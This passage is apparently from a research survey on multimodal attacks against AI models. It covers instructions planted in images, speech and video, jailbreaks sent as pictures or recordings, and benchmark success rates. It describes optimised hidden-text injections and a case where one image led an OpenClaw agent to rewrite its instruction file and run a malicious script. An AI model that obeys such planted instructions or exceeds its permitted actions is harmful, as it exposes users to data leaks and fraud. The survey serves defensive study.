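Typed text was strongest in four of the 12 comparisons: all three of Qwen's and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. On-screen text was strongest in the other eight. Speech was never strongest, but it was stronger than typed text in five comparisons. Some of the differences on MMA-Bench are only about one percentage point, so the exact order matters less than the fact that no format was consistently strongest.

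The rates on WorldSense are high partly because the models chose the planted answer 10% to 18% of the time even without an attack. The message there was also more specific because it quoted one of the answer options. When Chen and Ghadiyaram varied the spoken message for Qwen, it succeeded 23% of the time if it named only the option's letter, 64% if it read out the option's content, and 82% if another model had written it for the attack.

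A difference in task explains much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. Their attacks asked for an action unrelated to the user's request, such as a bank transfer, so the model could resist by treating the command as content rather than as an instruction to follow. A false answer addresses the user's own question. A model answering a question about a video is supposed to use what people say in it and what appears on the screen, and captions are often right. Training that presents images and speech as sources of information could make a model less likely to follow instructions in them but more likely to accept their claims as true.

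Chen and Ghadiyaram also put the typed text in the prompt alongside the user's question, while Zhang and colleagues put it in an outside document. The weak results for typed text against the Gemini models are surprising, because one might expect text in the prompt to carry more authority. The two studies share few models, so differences in training could also help explain their different results.

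Other research on conflicting facts supports the distinction between obeying and believing. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models would otherwise have answered. They presented each passage as text or as an image of the same text, and measured the difference as

gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) ÷ (image rate + text rate)

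where each rate is the share of questions on which the model consistently followed the passage. On each of two datasets, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often. Most of the gaps were small. The largest, 42.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, means that it followed images 2.5 times as often as text.

The preference became unstable when a model received a text and an image that supported different wrong answers. Reversing their order reversed the preferred format for eight models on one dataset and six on the other. On the first dataset, InternVL3-8B strongly favoured whichever came second. Order can't explain Zhang and colleagues' result in the same way, because they tested both orders and the models preferred text overall.

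How a model preprocesses images can also matter. When Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B divide images the way another model, LLaVA, does, its gap changed from 9.7 in favour of images to 37.2 in favour of text. *Grounding on Request* (2026) likewise found that three small models all favoured text on one set of factual conflicts, but the two Qwen models among them favoured images on two other sets. A developer therefore can't assume that a false statement is less persuasive as an image. Rendering a supplier's email as an image might stop the clerk from following a planted command to send mail, but not from accepting a false bank balance in the same message.

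### Speech and on-screen text together

The counting formula treats each channel as a separate attempt, but a video can carry the same false answer in its sound and picture at once, and the two may reinforce each other. Chen and Ghadiyaram tested this on MMA-Bench, where Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave the planted answer to visual questions 24.3% of the time with speech alone, 50.3% with on-screen text alone and 83.1% with both.

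If speech and text worked independently, the formula would give 62.4%. Even if they never worked on the same question, at least one would work on only 24.3 + 50.3 = 74.6% of questions. The combined attack must therefore have succeeded on some questions where neither message worked alone. The same was true in five of the eight comparisons across four models, though the combined rates were much lower for the Gemini models, at most 19.9%. Adding speech did not raise the success rate against Gemini 3.7 Flash on visual questions.

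This effect depended on the messages agreeing. When the speech and the on-screen text named different wrong answers, Qwen chose the one on the screen for 57.6% of visual questions and the spoken one for 20.5%. An attacker can easily make the two agree by controlling the whole video, but not by only speaking near a microphone.

Chen and Ghadiyaram also planted commands in a simulated robot task. Given two camera images and a spoken instruction, Qwen had to choose one of ten tasks, and it chose correctly in 90% of 200 trials without an attack. A competing spoken instruction made it choose the attacker's task in 25% of trials. When matching text also appeared in one camera image, the rate rose to 70%. The experiment had no trials with the text alone, so the text may account for most of the increase.

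## Whether refusals hold when a harmful request arrives as an image or recording

A model that ignores planted instructions won't necessarily refuse harmful requests, because in a jailbreak the request comes from the user. An assistant that ignores every command hidden in an invoice might still explain how to forge a prescription if the user sends the question as a photo instead of typing it.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly from text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, explain that unsafe images and videos are harder to collect than unsafe text, so multimodal models typically inherit their refusals from their underlying language model. A model may therefore fail to refuse a request in an image that it would refuse as text. Unlike the modality gap for planted instructions, this weakness helps the attacker.

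### Failures on altered images and recordings

The most alarming numbers come from *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on 1,900 prompts: 190 typed, 570 presented as images and 1,140 as recordings. It credits two earlier test sets, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, with showing that images could get past models' refusals. All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, and five had helped develop the tool that generated many of the prompts, so the company has an interest in the prompts looking effective.

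On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, altered images succeeded up to 89% of the time against Meta's Llama 4 models, and altered recordings up to 75% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% against GPT-4o's audio version. But success rates on the same topics peaked at 17% to 24% for GLM-4.5V and the version of GPT-4o that reads images. On general harmful content, most altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time.

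Speaking the request caused only part of the failure. Unaltered speech succeeded 25% of the time against GPT-4o's audio version on the weapons topics and 19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost never in most other cases. Altering the recording raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 25% to 74%.

The paper contrasts that 74% with a rate of 0% for GPT-4o on text. But the typed requests went to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the recordings went to a separate audio model from October 2024, so the contrast doesn't show that a single model is vulnerable to audio but not to text. The paper also describes Llama 4 as weak on images and robust on audio, and Gemini as weak on audio and robust on images. But the reported tests included no recordings for Llama 4 and no images for Gemini, so they can't establish that the two models have opposite weaknesses.

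### The same scenario with and without a picture

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison. Experienced testers had written 363 harmful scenarios, each in a text-only version and a version with an image. Translators put them into Mexican Spanish, and the team gave every version to four models. Nine annotators per language rated each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5, which produced 52,272 ratings. The team set a low threshold for a successful attack, counting any rating above 1.

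Text-only versions succeeded 26.0% of the time and versions with images 24.4%.

| Model | Text only | With image | Odds of a more harmful rating, text relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.0% | 10.7% | 1.15 |
| GPT-5 | 14.1% | 15.3% | 0.88 |
| Qwen Omni | 33.5% | 33.4% | 1.04 |
| Pixtral Large | 44.4% | 38.1% | 1.44 |

*Attack success rates averaged over both languages, and odds ratios for the severity of harm, from Ford and colleagues. The ratio for Qwen Omni is statistically compatible with no difference.*

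Image versions therefore beat text versions only on GPT-5, and by about one percentage point. On Pixtral Large, text was clearly more effective.

After adjusting for differences between prompts and annotators, the team found that GPT-5's odds of failure were 1.23 times those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for text and 1.65 times for prompts with images. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). In the unadjusted rates, adding an image raised GPT-5's odds of failure by about 10% and lowered Claude's by about 12%, so more than half of the widening comes from Claude doing better with images rather than from GPT-5 doing worse.

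The overall order of the four models was the same with and without images. In Spanish, however, GPT-5 failed less often than Claude on text-only prompts (10.5% against 12.3%) and more often on prompts with images (12.0% against 10.5%). Language also changed which model failed most often. Pixtral Large's failure rate fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. Different people rated the two languages, but if the Spanish annotators had simply been more lenient, both models' rates would have fallen.

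The image versions are a weak test of moving a harmful request from text into an image, because 211 of the 363 paired harmful text with a harmless picture. Only 89 put the text inside the image. These were the least effective kind, with half the odds of success of harmful text beside a harmless picture. However, the different kinds of image version came from different scenarios, which may not have been equally persuasive.

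All the authors work at Appen, which runs its own annotation platform. The company therefore has a commercial interest in their recommendation for more testing by native-speaking annotators, but not obviously in their finding that images add little.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, used the English scenarios on the same four models. It also found that images made little difference for GPT-5 (27.4% with images, 26.2% without) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (19% and 20%). But these rates are much higher than the English rates in the later paper, *Same Model, Different Weakness*. The two papers also disagree about whether newer models are harder to attack, and neither is good evidence of a trend. The earlier one reports that GPT and Claude models became easier to attack from one generation to the next. The later one reports that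 GPT's rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the first number covers only English and the second averages English with Spanish. GPT-5's English rate was 18.1%, so there was little change.

### Requests that depend on the picture

Refusals weaken much more when the model has to combine the words and the picture to understand the request. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench with their text-only versions.

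| Model | Refused as text | Refused with image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |

*Refusal rates, from* MMAligner.

To check whether the models could have misunderstood the image versions, which could explain the result, the team had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the two versions. Each judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs expressed the same intent. When the four open models failed to refuse, 83% to 98% of their responses at least partly addressed the harmful request.

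A response that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, though. In a later test on part of the same collection, the untrained Qwen model refused only 36.5% of the image requests, yet a safety classifier judged 86.0% of its responses harmless. This helps to explain why this study and Ford's reached such different conclusions, because one counted refusals and the other counted harmful responses. The prompts also differed, as Ford's testers wrote theirs to get past refusals even as text, which left less protection for an image to remove.

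*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of harmful words and harmful pictures by varying both the typed query and the image for 472 harmful intentions. This gave about 11,300 test cases for each of ten open models. When the typed query was openly harmful, five of the models refused more than 90% of the time regardless of the image.

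The models differed much more when the typed query was neutral and only the image conveyed the harm. They refused 62% to 100% of the time when the image contained harmful words, but 10% to 93% when it was a harmful picture. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89% of the images with words and 58% of the pictures, while GLM-4.1V refused 62% and 10%. Being able to read text in images seems to help, since a model that turns the image into words can apply what it learned from text. This ability offers less protection when the image has no words.

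### Spoken requests

Models that refuse a harmful request in text don't always refuse it in speech. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,414 items, including recordings of 26 voices, and used GPT-5.5 to grade the responses. Volunteers recorded unsafe requests and stereotypes in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, with none of the alterations that Kumar and colleagues used.

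Refusals were weakest overall for spoken requests, with 10% to 44% of responses unsafe or borderline. The open models generally did worst on speech and best on text. Adding a recording of silence or background noise to a typed request also tended to weaken refusals. For one open model, Voxtral, non-speech audio raised the share of unsafe or borderline responses by up to 20 percentage points. The typed request was the same with and without the audio, so misheard speech can't explain the increase.

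The commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-realtime-2, did better, giving fully unsafe responses at most 3.1% of the time. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest, although 9.9% of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages.

The comparison between speech and text isn't exact, because the spoken items combined a recording with a short typed question while the text items were entirely typed. Developers could run closer comparisons on their own models, but few publish any. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 11 reported safety tests.

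### Whether refusals learned from text carry over

A model might fail to refuse an image request because it has no working refusal mechanism for images, or because the image doesn't trigger the one it has. *MMAligner* tested this inside four open models. The team compared the models' internal vectors for harmless text and for harmful text that they refused, and found the direction that best separated the two. If h is the vector for a new request, μ the average for harmless requests and d the refusal direction, the model tends to refuse when

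(h − μ) · d > τ

where τ is a threshold that the team estimated separately for text and for images.

They then took 50 harmless image requests per model and pushed their vectors along d by the threshold amount, which made the models refuse 68% to 92% of them. Pushing equally far in the opposite direction produced refusals 0% to 8% of the time, and pushing in an unrelated direction did so 0% to 18% of the time. So the refusal mechanism the models learned from text still works when the input includes an image, but harmful image requests often fall short of the threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests passed it, compared with 42.6% of the image versions.

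Developers can use refusal signals taken from text to strengthen refusals without collecting harmful images, although simply amplifying these signals can make a model refuse harmless images too. When D'Incà and colleagues amplified the refusal direction at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images. Its representations of images, safe or not, already pointed towards refusal. Subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images removed much of this bias. Their full method raised refusals of video jailbreaks by 59.4 percentage points on Qwen3-VL. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), refusal signals taken from harmful text likewise made two models more likely to refuse risky combinations of image and text.

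Strengthening a small set of neurons may be harder to do for harm that appears only in a picture. Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that control refusal and found an average of 88 per model for text, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons in any model, and disabling those had no consistent effect. These models' recognition of visual harm is spread more widely, so developers have no small set of neurons to strengthen.

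Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Curse* that the more similarly a model represents speech and text, the more its behaviour, including its weaknesses, carries over from one to the other.

### Training on images

Training on image requests can close much of the gap, at least in small open models. MMAligner trains a model to move harmful image requests just past the refusal threshold while leaving harmless ones where they were. After training on 200 pairs of examples, all four models refused between 99% and 100% of the remaining 772 harmful image requests. The paper's starting refusal rates conflict, with LLaVA-1.5 refusing 0.6% of image requests in one test and 25.4% in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

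The improvement carried over to requests from other collections, including jailbreaks, where refusals averaged 98.5%. Scores on two general tests of image understanding fell by less than two points on average. Those tests contain ordinary questions, so they don't measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The type of training mattered more than the presence of images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 examples produced an average refusal rate of only 67%. Another training method reached 100% but also made the models refuse many harmless questions. When the team attacked its own method with full access to the trained models, altering the images produced harmful answers at most 5% of the time. That attack ran for only ten optimisation steps, though, and a longer one might succeed more often.

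Refusals can also depend on what a model is asked to do with an image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared answering a question about an image with grounding (locating what a request describes in the image). Across 15,401 harmful pairs, models refused substantially less often when grounding. Fine-tuning on both tasks increased refusals in each, and the improvement extended to a kind of safety problem left out of training. But 14,578 of the pairs concerned social bias, so the result is stronger evidence about stereotypes than about dangerous instructions.

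## Whether stronger models resist planted instructions better

Newer models usually resist planted instructions better than the models they replace, but the most capable models are not always the hardest to hijack. A model that reads more formats is less dangerous if it rarely follows planted instructions in any of them. The evidence comes from attack studies, AI companies' own reports and public competitions, which sometimes rank the same models in opposite orders.

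### Six models and a persistent attacker

In *Repeat-After-Me*, the attacker controls only one picture. The user asks an ordinary question about a document, so the planted text has to divert the model from a real task. The paper uses 100 documents and questions from DocVQA, a public collection, and sets the attacker two goals. The first is to make the model reveal a private detail about an invented user, which the developer's instructions include but ask the model not to disclose. The second is to make the model call a particular tool with exactly the arguments the attacker chose, although its instructions allow the tool only when the user's request requires it. A response that describes the call without making it, or gets one argument wrong, does not count.

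The attacker puts text in the picture that instructs the model to begin its response with particular words, after which it can still answer the user's question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 32 versions of this text per round and scored how close each response came to the goal. The best version became the starting point for the next round. Over 50 rounds, the attacker could make up to 1,600 queries per document.

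| Model | Tool call, one try | Tool call, library | Tool call, up to 1,600 queries | Private detail, up to 1,600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

*Attack success rates from* Repeat-After-Me. *The library is a collection of wordings based on earlier successes.*

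Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted malicious tool calls best. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, another leading commercial model, failed as often as InternVL3.5-38B, an open model with 38 billion parameters. InternVL also kept private details secret more often than any commercial model. The ranking therefore depended on the attacker's goal, and general capability did not predict it well.

The gap between models also depended on how many tries the attacker had. With one try, the tool-call attack worked eight times as often on Gemini as on Claude. With up to 1,600 queries, it worked less than twice as often. The median successful attack took 17 rounds (about 540 queries) against Claude and one round against Gemini. Claude's greater resistance therefore protects well against someone who can send only a few files, but much less well against someone who can practise with hundreds of queries.

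An attacker can prepare planted instructions without testing them on the victim's own assistant. Successful wordings still worked 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini when they were put on a different picture and paired with a different question. Wordings developed against Claude worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

The team also tried the style of attack used in VPI-Bench, an earlier benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These attacks state the attacker's goal in ordinary language within the image. They never extracted a private detail from the three commercial models, and they got the models to call the tool the attacker wanted at most 18% of the time. VPI-Bench had reported successful attacks on the commercial systems it tested, but the later study used newer models and required more exact results, so it doesn't show how much of the difference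 came from better models.

### Visible and nearly invisible text

The team normally put the planted text on a black strip at the top of the picture. It then tried other positions and smaller type, and faded the strip until it almost matched the page.

| Model | Clear, at the top | Centre | 8-pixel type | Nearly invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
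| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 63% | 76% | 77% |

*Success rates for malicious tool calls, from* Repeat-After-Me.

Against Claude and GPT-5.5, the attacker had to choose between hiding the text from people and making it work on the model. Against Gemini, the attacker could hide the text with almost no loss of effectiveness. A person who opened the picture would probably notice a command clear enough to work on Claude or GPT-5.5. But a visible command is enough when nobody looks at the picture, as when an assistant processes hundreds of invoices overnight.

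Claude and GPT-5.5 may have been unable to read the faint text, or they may have read it and given it less weight. The second explanation is possible because most of the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment could copy almost invisible instructions. If the first is right, a successor with sharper vision could be easier to attack with hidden text. A copying test like Liu and colleagues' would help show which explanation is right. In either case, the drop to 0% applies only to text that reaches the model as pixels, not to hidden text that software extracts from a PDF.

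### The companies' own tests

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic published in September, includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with AI developers and British and American government institutes. Gray Swan had invited the public to attack leading models in competitions, then selected 1,804 attacks that worked well on several of those models. The benchmark's 37 scenarios cover coding, the use of other tools and control of a computer screen. A successful attack causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

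| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

*Chance that at least one attack succeeds, from Anthropic.*

If the attempts were independent, the single-attempt rates would imply attack success rates of 5.8% for Opus 5 and 8.6% for Fable 5 after 15 attempts. The measured rates are somewhat lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Even a very low rate can matter. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, which at 0.1% per attempt would compromise one assistant on average.

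Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through screen control. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The gap between screen control and coding was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack it in a restricted coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered that chance only to 57.1%.

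These results fit the earlier concern that training models to operate screens makes them more likely to obey text in images, but they don't isolate the effect of images, because screen tasks also differ from coding in their goals, length and available actions. Web browsing doesn't always produce high attack success rates. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129, a standard approximation of the 95% upper limit when no attacks succeed).

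OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, in which the command is in material a tool supplies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77%. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find such weaknesses.

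Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, indirect attacks succeeded about a quarter less often against GPT-6 Sol than against GPT-5.6 Sol. These averages combine several kinds of environment, so they don't show whether images were more dangerous than text.

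### Newer models and bigger models

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers more developers and more recent models. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and checks whether the agent leaks data, installs ransomware or does other serious damage. In the November 2026 results, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest rate of the 22 models, and 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon. Several developers had both an older and a newer model among the 22.

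| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: 38.6% | Muse Wonder: 15.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max: 36.2% | Qwen3.8-Max: 30.5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2: 39.0% | GLM-5.3: 37.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 10.0% | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |

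*Attack success rates from PromptArmor, with five attempts. Margins of error range from about 4 to 7 percentage points.*

Three of the seven newer models were clearly harder to attack. Three showed little or no change given the margins of error, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly easier to attack than Kimi K3. Some pairs compare different product lines as well as different generations. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and it advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates. That interest could inflate the rates overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why some models improved and others didn't.

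A larger model isn't necessarily safer than a smaller one from the same generation. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The differences are small, but Sol had the highest rate, when it should have had the lowest if capability protected a model.

Zou and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a public competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. A model's resistance had only a limited correlation with its size or capability.

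Training against planted instructions explains at least some of the improvement. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described fine-tuning Gemini on realistic, automatically generated attacks to teach it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request. This lowered the attack success rate without greatly affecting performance on normal tasks, so a developer can make a model more resistant without first making it more capable.

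General capability may still help a model resist, for example by making it better at recognising that a request in an invoice doesn't come from the clerk. But attackers can also use strong models to write their attacks. *Repeat-After-Me* used Claude Opus 4.6 as its attacker because it performed best among the models that didn't refuse the work. The paper recommends testing future models against attackers of similar ability.

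### Why the scores are hard to compare

Claude Opus 5's attack success rate varied widely between tests. It was 0% in Anthropic's browser scenarios and 10.0% in PromptArmor's office tasks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was 2.0% after 15 attempts in one report, according to The Decoder, and 4.8% in a later one. Fable 5's rate on that benchmark rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it publishes, and began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 became less secure.

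Different tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, gives indirect attack success rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. The Opus 5 figure matches that model's Gray Swan result after 15 attempts, so both figures probably come from that benchmark. In PromptArmor's tests, GPT-6 Astra had the lower rate, 7.6% against 10.0% for Opus 5, though the margins of error overlap.

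Competitions also bias the comparison, because people who attack a particular model adapt their wording to it. A benchmark built from their successful attacks is therefore harder for that model than for one released later. For this reason, Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. This avoids one unfair comparison but doesn't show how the newer models would fare if hundreds of people spent weeks attacking them.

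The products in a comparison may also have different protections. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards made specifically for prompt injection, but with classifiers that block dangerous requests. The classifiers redirected about half of Fable 5.1's coding attempts to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This made little difference, as one of 1,653 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with four of 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have extra safeguards.

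A small change in the developer's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most vulnerable of the three commercial models to malicious tool calls, at 85%. Adding an instruction to treat text in images as data reduced Gemini's rate to 14%, Claude's to 11% and GPT-5.5's only to 36%. The attacker did not revise the images to defeat this instruction, so an adaptive attack might do better.

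How often planted instructions succeed also depends on the user's own request. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested twelve commands written in bright purple on photographs, and they succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. But *Repeat-After-Me* points out that the model had no real user task in these tests. A model with nothing else to do may reasonably treat the words in a picture as its instructions.

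The position of the image in the conversation may have a similar effect. *Repeat-After-Me* attached its images to the user's message. It expects attacks to work less well when a tool returns the image, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than users. Two studies could therefore get different results from the same model and image.

### A cleaner comparison

To measure the effect of a new input channel, researchers would have to hold other differences fixed. They could train one copy of a language model to accept images and give a second copy an equal amount of further training on text, including descriptions of the same images. Both copies would then receive the same safety training, instructions and tools.

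The same attacker, with the same number of queries, would first use text to attack both copies of the model, one with vision and one without. A difference in the results would show that adding vision had changed the model's resistance to text attacks. The attacker would then attack the copy with vision using images alone, and finally using text and images together. Recording the result of every case would show which cases succeed through either channel alone, and repeating the experiment with other base models would show whether the findings were general.

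Such an experiment would need many cases. For two separate samples, the usual approximation for the number needed per copy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the researchers would need about 680 cases per copy. They could manage with fewer if they tried the same cases on both copies, since differences between cases would then partly cancel out. The earlier screenshot test on Gemini 2.5 Flash had only about 105 trials in each condition.

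No published study appears to have carried out the full design, but one experiment in *Repeat-After-Me* comes fairly close. It simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a public channel on the chat service Discord, where a stranger tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own configuration files. The agent had instructions not to follow commands in outside data, and its software wrapped strangers' messages in further warnings.

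| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

*Success rates over 100 attack goals, from* Repeat-After-Me.

This is strong evidence that an open image channel can help an attacker who can already use text. Adding images raised the success rate by 90 percentage points for GPT-5.5 here, whereas in the AgentDojo tests on GPT-5.4 mini it could have raised it by at most 7.7 points. OpenClaw's defences probably explain part of the difference, because the warnings surrounded the stranger's text but not the picture.

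The two attacks still differed in more than the channel. The text-only attack faked earlier parts of a conversation, while the image attack also asked for a particular response. No trial used the image alone, so the result doesn't show how much the accompanying text contributed. Both conditions used a model that could already process images, so the experiment measured what an attacker gains by sending an image. It didn't test whether training the model to process images had made it more likely to follow planted instructions.

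### The same success rate with more powerful tools

Anthropic notes that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker could exploit. The tools in the *Repeat-After-Me* tests included one for paying bills and another for giving a guest access to a smart lock. An attack that succeeds 47% of the time is much more dangerous with these tools than with one that looks up the weather.

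A single tool can greatly increase the harm from an attack. The OpenClaw agent, for example, could write to files such as TOOLS.md, which its software loads into the model's standing instructions at every launch. A stranger who got one sentence into that file could give later commands the developer's authority. In the team's demonstration on a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, one picture and one message made the agent change the file, and a follow-up message got it to download and run a malicious script. The altered instructions would remain until someone noticed them.

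Suppose an attacker wants an agent to carry out five forbidden actions, and each planted picture has a 47% chance of success. If the agent can't rewrite its own instructions, the attacker needs five separate successes. The chance of getting all five on the first try is 0.47⁵, or about 2.3%, if the attempts are independent. If the agent can rewrite its instructions, and the new instructions always permit the actions, one success is enough, so the chance of all five actions rises to 47% even though the model obeys planted pictures no more often.

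## What software security has found about complexity and vulnerability counts

The attack on OpenClaw exploited the model's behaviour, but a new channel also adds conventional code, because each file format needs a decoder. Security experts have long called complexity the enemy of security. If they are right, a system that opens more kinds of file should have more vulnerabilities, however well its model resists planted instructions. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing the complexity of programs with the vulnerabilities found in them.

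### Testing the saying

Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of code complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A function that runs straight from start to finish scores 1, and each simple yes-or-no branch adds 1. More paths give the programmer more cases to think about and the tester more to try, so mistakes become easier to make and harder to notice.

Shin and Williams (2008), in *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, compared nine complexity measures with known security problems in the JavaScript engine of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The highest correlation was 0.30. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so complexity accounted for at most 0.30² = 9%. (The researchers correlated rankings, so this is variation in rank.)

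Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, ran a larger test on 34 releases of Firefox and on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. Each program had more than two million lines of code. They counted a file as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release. They measured complexity, code churn (how often and how much developers had changed a file) and developer activity, such as how many people had worked on it. At least 24 of the 28 measures distinguished vulnerable files from the others in both programs. Models combining all three kinds of measure found over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others.

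These results are less useful than they sound, because fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable. Suppose a program has 10,000 files, of which 140 are vulnerable:

vulnerable files flagged = 0.80 × 140 = 112

other files flagged = 0.25 × 9,860 = 2,465

share of flagged files that are vulnerable = 112 ÷ (112 + 2,465) ≈ 4.3%

A flagged file is about three times as likely to be vulnerable as an average one, but 96% of flagged files are false alarms. The team also measured the share of flagged files that were vulnerable and found it was below 5%. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged about 2,640 files. At one file a day, an inspector would need more than seven years to read them.

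Used alone, complexity measures did worst of the three kinds. In the Linux kernel, no model using only complexity reached the team's target of finding 70% of vulnerable files with at most 25% false alarms. In Firefox such models often reached it, but they tended to flag long files, so an inspector would have had to read 74% to 85% of the code, at best 7% less than by choosing files at random.

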